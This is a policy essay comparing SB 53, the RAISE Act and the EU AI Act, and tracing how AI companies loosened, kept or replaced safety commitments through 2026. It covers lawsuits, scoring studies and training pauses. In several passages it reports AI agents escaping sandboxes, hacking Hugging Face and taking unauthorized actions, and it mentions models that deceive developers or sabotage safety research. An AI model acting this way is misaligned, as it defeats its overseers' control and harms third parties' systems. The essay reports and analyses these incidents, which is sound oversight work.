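| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code |
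|---|---|---|---|
| What to publish | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries where needed to reduce risk; full versions go to the Commission |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Log the change and the reasons; send the new text to the Commission within five business days |
| False statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless reasonable and in good faith | Much the same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
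| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties in August 2025; fines in August 2026 |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations to fine it the same amount.

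Both state laws also treat missing a commitment differently from loosening one. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. If SB 53 had been in force and those rules had been in Anthropic's legal framework, the three-day delay could have been a violation. The change to six months would have been legal as long as the company published the new rule with its reasons.

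In the earlier model, SB 53 therefore raises the penalty, A, for a company that misses a commitment, but barely changes it for one that openly loosens a commitment. It raises p slightly in both cases, because a company can't rewrite its framework secretly. A sensible lawyer would then advise the company to make fewer precise promises and to rewrite any it's about to miss.

European law is stricter with companies that loosen their frameworks. Under the code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria it set beforehand. This rule is fairly close to the pause commitment Anthropic removed from its RSP in February 2026, seven months after agreeing to sign the code. Companies still judge the risks themselves, but the Commission can ask to see their reasoning and fine developers whose safeguards fall short of the Act.

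### Did broken promises cause these laws?

Weakened safety commitments could not have prompted the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the companies made any of these commitments. Negotiators agreed on its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. The release of ChatGPT is a much better explanation for the general-purpose rules.

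California's effort also began too early to be a response to Kahn's article. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the article appeared. When OpenAI opposed the bill that August, Wiener replied that he was asking large AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risk, as they had already committed to do. His argument didn't depend on any company having broken that commitment.

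Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener added the framework rules to SB 53 on July 9, 2025. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card the same day, so this lapse can't have been his reason for adding them.

The best evidence that failed promises mattered is in the findings of SB 53. The legislature notes there that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or well enough to protect the public. This criticism of voluntary reporting applies equally to a company that published a promised report late and to one that never promised anything.

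When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Five months later, Anthropic cited competition when it removed its pause commitment. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company had wanted a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. In New York, Hochul gave different reasons for signing the RAISE Act, mainly California's example and the federal government's failure to act.

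Saunders (2024), a former member of the Superalignment team, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". He said the incentive to put speed first affected the whole industry and that "a policy response is needed". Unlike the legislatures of California and New York, Congress hasn't passed a law requiring safety frameworks.

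The content of the laws also suggests which broken commitments influenced lawmakers. None of the laws requires a company to spend a share of its compute on safety research, so the best-known broken promise isn't reflected in them. SB 53 requires a report by the day a model is released, which would address late model cards. It also protects whistleblowers, and was mainly a whistleblower bill before Wiener expanded it. OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements could plausibly have influenced those protections, although the agreements weren't a weakened safety commitment.

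I think the companies' promises shaped these laws much more than the breaking of those promises did. Anthropic and OpenAI invented the safety framework, and legislators copied it. Kokotajlo described roughly this plan, in which voluntary commitments would become a template for law. Even if OpenAI had given its researchers all the compute it had promised them, SB 53 would probably read the same.

### Anthropic's second framework

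A company subject to SB 53 can choose which document becomes its legal framework. In December 2025, a few weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic says the RSP "remains our voluntary safety policy", which can go beyond what the law requires or differ from it.

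The compliance framework covers more types of risk than the RSP. It has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for sabotage and loss of control, and for harmful manipulation. The RSP has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

Nathan Calvin of Encode says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker alternative to its own safety policy. He objects that this alternative, the compliance framework, is weaker in an important area because it has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but it can meet that requirement without limiting anything. Internal use matters a great deal for automated AI research, since a company could rely on a model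 for months without releasing it.

Amodei argues that the separate framework is necessary for flexibility. There is a reasonable case for this. If every sentence of the RSP were legally binding, Anthropic's lawyers would want to remove anything ambitious, and outsiders would learn less about what the company hopes to do. But the arrangement also lets Anthropic miss a commitment in the RSP, such as the deadline for a Risk Report, without automatically breaking SB 53.

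Anthropic didn't need the second document to drop the pause commitment. Even if the RSP had been its legal framework, SB 53 would have required it only to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both straight away. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern, so falsely claiming to have followed the RSP could still be illegal.

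### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that rating required safeguards in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them.

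OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card, and it believed the model lacked that ability. Nolan reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests.

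The Midas Project responded that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Calvin, who had also read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's position would have been stronger if it had clarified the rule before it had a model to release, but as with the compute pledge, it explained what it had meant only once people could ask whether it had complied.

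OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the rule and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. The good-faith exception wouldn't settle the matter, because it protects honest statements about compliance but doesn't excuse a failure to comply. A court would have to decide what the framework required.

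In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, which is easier to check. OpenAI promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, to assess each new model for four risks and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. One of the four risks is loss of control, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack.

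OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under the Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

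If a court counted every missing tier as a violation, three models with four tiers each would make twelve violations, for a maximum fine of $12 million. If it counted one violation per model, the maximum would be $3 million. At its 2025 pace of $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $12 million in a little over five hours. A company that cared only about money wouldn't delay a major release to avoid either fine.

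The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later over a different matter, under older laws.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

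Bonta also alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, isolated environments that models shouldn't be able to leave. He says the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

Bonta accuses OpenAI of describing its safeguards as better than they were, not of later weakening a commitment. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the legal claims as unfair competition, including through deceptive statements and unsafe practices, and creating a public nuisance. None of the listed claims concerns the 20% pledge, the 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework or SB 53.

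The list also doesn't include what OpenAI promised Bonta. When he allowed its corporate restructuring in October 2025, he announced that he had secured concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The public assurances still increase OpenAI's legal risk. Bonta could have brought the nuisance claim even if the company had said nothing about safety, because that claim depends on the danger to other people's computers. But the deception claim requires a misleading act or statement, and a developer that had promised less would have given him fewer statements to challenge.

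Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with Bonta's office.

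Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the unlawful ones. He also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for every one of a million misled Californians, the penalty would be $5 billion. The order may matter more than the money, but Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts the case will move fast enough to have any effect unless Bonta seeks a preliminary injunction.

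Other states have asked for more from OpenAI. Their suits mostly concern people harmed or deceived by ChatGPT, although several also cite the security incidents. According to Vinyas, their requests range from disclosure of incidents to a halt on developing or evaluating new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. A court that ordered such a halt would be imposing something like a pause commitment, broader than any OpenAI had made.

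Four nonprofits filed a similar suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days before Bonta's. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), begins with the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and argues that the companies are knowingly building something they can't control. The companies' candor about danger therefore helps the plaintiffs too, and it would be in the complaint even if the companies had kept every safety promise.

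### The White House accepts new promises

On September 29, 2026, between the Hugging Face attack and Bonta's lawsuit, AI companies signed another set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

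Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed the White House commitments of July 2023. OpenAI promised independent audits in December 2023 but made them discretionary in 2025. It broke up its Preparedness team the month before it signed the accord. So the federal government was accepting promises from OpenAI much like ones the company had already loosened or abandoned.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures from the start. In January 2025 the president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests to the government, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The administration might have chosen an accord regardless of what had happened to the 2023 commitments, so its choice doesn't mean that officials had examined those commitments and found them reliable.

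California, New York and the EU no longer rely on promises alone. The European code is voluntary, but a law backs it. The federal approach has also become more specific. The accord's first deadline is less than four weeks away, whereas the 2023 commitments had no dates. Levy and colleagues found a larger penalty for breaking promises to act, and hiring an auditor by December 31 is as definite an action as any company has promised.

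The deadline for companies to hire an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards, so it will be easy to see whether each company has hired one but harder to tell what the auditor is supposed to do.

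## Did the companies and their rivals behave differently afterwards?

The companies that signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord may have learned from the first round. A company that weakens a commitment and isn't punished might do it again, or make vaguer promises next time. Its rivals might decide they can safely do the same.

### Clauses about careless rivals

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all made their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. METR's 2023 proposal for such frameworks already suggested an exception in case other developers rushed ahead. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a narrow exception for emergencies, and later versions of the frameworks went further.

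| Date | Company | When it may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other organizations don't adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
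| April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Even one serious competitor is careless | Publish Risk Reports, with extra approvals for any that rely heavily on rivals' risks |

The dates are consistent with each retreat making the next one easier. OpenAI added its clause exactly six months after Anthropic, with a similar trigger and a similar duty to acknowledge what it was doing. AI News reported that OpenAI's clause was "drawing particular attention". Anthropic went further ten months later, so the attention can't have deterred it much.

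The companies don't seem to have copied the wording of their clauses from one another. Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which is closer to what Anthropic did a year later than to anything OpenAI wrote. All three companies knew of METR's idea and faced the same competition. When Kaplan explained Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, he complained that competitors were "blazing ahead", referring to their speed rather than their frameworks. Shared pressure explains more of this than imitation does, though later clauses were probably easier to approve because the first company to add one went unpunished.

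These clauses can also trigger one another even if no developer imitates another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own requirements in response, and a third could then cite both as reasons to lower its own.

Good practices can spread between rivals too. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies.

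The best recent example is giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in a September 2026 essay, Altman made a similar promise that month, and the White House accord soon recommended similar steps to the whole industry. If recruits do lead rivals to raise their standards in this way, Anthropic also gave up some of its influence over rivals when it dropped the pause commitment.

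### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared what twelve companies had committed to. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, took their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

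Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers were copying few of each other's strictest rules. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had promised to publish a framework but hadn't done so.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. In the most striking case, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version that August did not. Between the two, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI would have had to address this if the draft had been in force. The company may have removed the thresholds for some other reason, but without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell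 whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

Google DeepMind scored 20%, one point below Meta, even though it was the only company to cover all four kinds of risk on the researchers' list. It lost points for phrases that left it discretion, such as saying that its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind places well above Meta in other rankings, which also include research and model cards.

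That difference illustrates the study's main limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A careless developer with a detailed document would therefore score higher than a careful one that publishes little. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

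Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of the RSP. No framework scored above 50% on whether the company would halt development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's promise to do so was among the best, but the company removed it in February 2026.

### From duties to goals

In the 2024 review that disclosed its lapses under the first RSP, Anthropic concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies" and that it had to track its compliance better. It could also have concluded that it should start its tests earlier.

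The Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0, takes this flexibility much further. Anthropic (2026) warns that the goals may change, but says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". The company keeps the old wording of each goal in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), so outsiders can count the results. It had closed these seven goals by October 19, 2026.

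| Goal | First deadline | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Met by July 8 |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Automated jailbreak search as good as outside bug hunters | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |
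| First phase of a plan for an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Deadline moved to September 30, then "broadly" met |
| Oversight of training data, and alignment tests | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, partly met |

Anthropic therefore met five goals, extended one and retired one. It recorded none as missed.

Some of the successes were substantial. For the jailbreak goal, Anthropic compared its automated system with outside bug hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took a day or two, while the bug hunts had taken weeks or months.

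The other two goals are less reassuring. Ten days before the security plan was due, Anthropic moved the deadline because it wanted the staff for broader security improvements. That is a reasonable choice, but it also meant that Anthropic didn't miss a deadline.

The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had planned to check training data against the constitution systematically. It did so for a while, then stopped doing it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company also admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. Retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no dated target for alignment, only a plan to keep the public constitution current.

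Anthropic can hardly fail to meet a few of its goals. One is to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal on regulating the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. It had similarly promised to announce either a new data retention goal or a decision not to set one. In May it announced that it wouldn't set one, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

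The data retention project went ahead anyway and led to the 30-day rule, which Anthropic introduced in June and relaxed in November. Anthropic introduced this costly safeguard without a public goal, but that also meant it had no public goal to be measured against when it loosened it.

### Why vague promises are cheaper to drop

Looser wording lowers both parts of the expected penalty in the earlier model. Outsiders are less likely to agree that the company broke its word (p), and those who do agree have less reason to be angry (A).

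Suppose a company could save $100 million by skipping some safety tests. If it had promised to finish them by June 30, it might expect a 60% chance of a $400 million penalty for skipping them, or $240 million on average, so it would run the tests. If it had written only that it aimed to run such tests where appropriate, it might expect a 20% chance of a $150 million penalty, or $30 million on average, so it would skip them.

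The lawyers who write the next framework can do the same calculation, so a missed commitment can lead to vaguer ones even at a company that means well.

The reply is that people learn more from honest goals than from promises nobody will keep. A company that thinks it has a 70% chance of finishing a hard project by December will promise something easier or nothing at all. If it can publish the project as a goal, outsiders learn what it is attempting. For several of its goals, Anthropic has also stated how confident it was of meeting them. In the retired goal, it had "high confidence" in the parts that didn't depend on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. By its own account, interpretability became an important part of its assessments, while the testing of its alignment arguments fell short. Outsiders would need a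 few years of Anthropic's forecasts, rather than one case, to judge them.

This reply is convincing about information, but a promise is also meant to change what a company does when keeping its word conflicts with its interests. Anthropic says that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it, as Williams and Freund note, so the main penalty is embarrassment. The Roadmap seems well suited to getting difficult projects finished, but not to stopping a launch.

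### OpenAI's pauses

Weaker promises did not always lead to less restraint. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to deploy after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI kept a larger run for future versions of Astra on hold until August 28.

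The incident wasn't the only reason OpenAI slowed Astra's development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework. Altman also appealed to the company's past statements, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

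This is the best evidence that a written rule still had some effect. But the rule for a Critical model was to halt, and OpenAI only slowed down. OpenAI could argue that it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical rating, which it announced on September 1, four days after restarting the large run. Eleven days after citing the framework, OpenAI confirmed that it was rewriting the document.

The repairs were also not enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again in September, and that the company again paused training to improve its security.

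Staff may have pushed OpenAI toward the first pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. Others credited the July letter in which employees of several developers asked for ways to slow AI development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who called the pauses a possible success for the letter. Roon added that next time the companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

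### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic initially said publicly that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It said this on August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause.

On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after all. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic said it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Because the pauses followed Anthropic's own incidents in July, OpenAI's example may have influenced the decision to disclose them more than the decision to pause.

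On November 30 Anthropic announced two further steps, which some headlines merged into one. The first was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

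The second step concerns finished models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm. Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic can still offer a new model to selected customers, as both leading companies had already been doing with some models.

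Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. This is a trial of a much longer wait that Amodei wants required by law, perhaps 60 to 90 days according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own more capable successors.

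Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, because a developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day at its third-quarter pace, so if its next model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would also cost the company about $770 million in revenue.

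Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. They may have been responding to weekend rumors that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, rather than rewarding caution. A short delay may also have reassured investors who had feared a longer one.

### What made them stop?

Anthropic's pause commitment was in force for 29 months, and according to the company, the situation it was written for never arose. In the nine months after removing it, Anthropic paused some training in the summer and then delayed a model. The better explanation is that its models had become more dangerous and had broken into real systems, not that the company became more cautious after removing the commitment.

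Events explain most of the timing. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed incidents. The November decision is harder to explain this way because Amodei denies that an incident caused it. But it followed a summer of break-ins, a critical statement signed by hundreds of people, and protests on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lotz also notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei may have been responding to all of this, or to his own view of the risk.

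The old RSP would probably have required something similar, and perhaps more, because Anthropic may soon cross the AI research threshold, which could have triggered a long pause. The November delay is also meant to improve security, but it ends when Anthropic's leaders are satisfied. A written rule is therefore most useful for deciding when a pause may end, especially if a rival releases a better model during the pause.

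Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

Amodei seems to agree about the value of rules, provided they apply to everyone. In his September essay he called for embedded evaluators, joint efforts by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China. In November he went further and called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). His proposal would write into law something close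 to the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its own policy.

Amodei still rejects stopping AI development altogether, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. A six-week pause with the share price up doesn't clearly meet that test, but a longer delay while OpenAI released a stronger model would. If Anthropic instead starts training in January, the public will know that its leaders were satisfied with their progress, but only its staff and embedded evaluators will be able to judge whether that satisfaction was justified.
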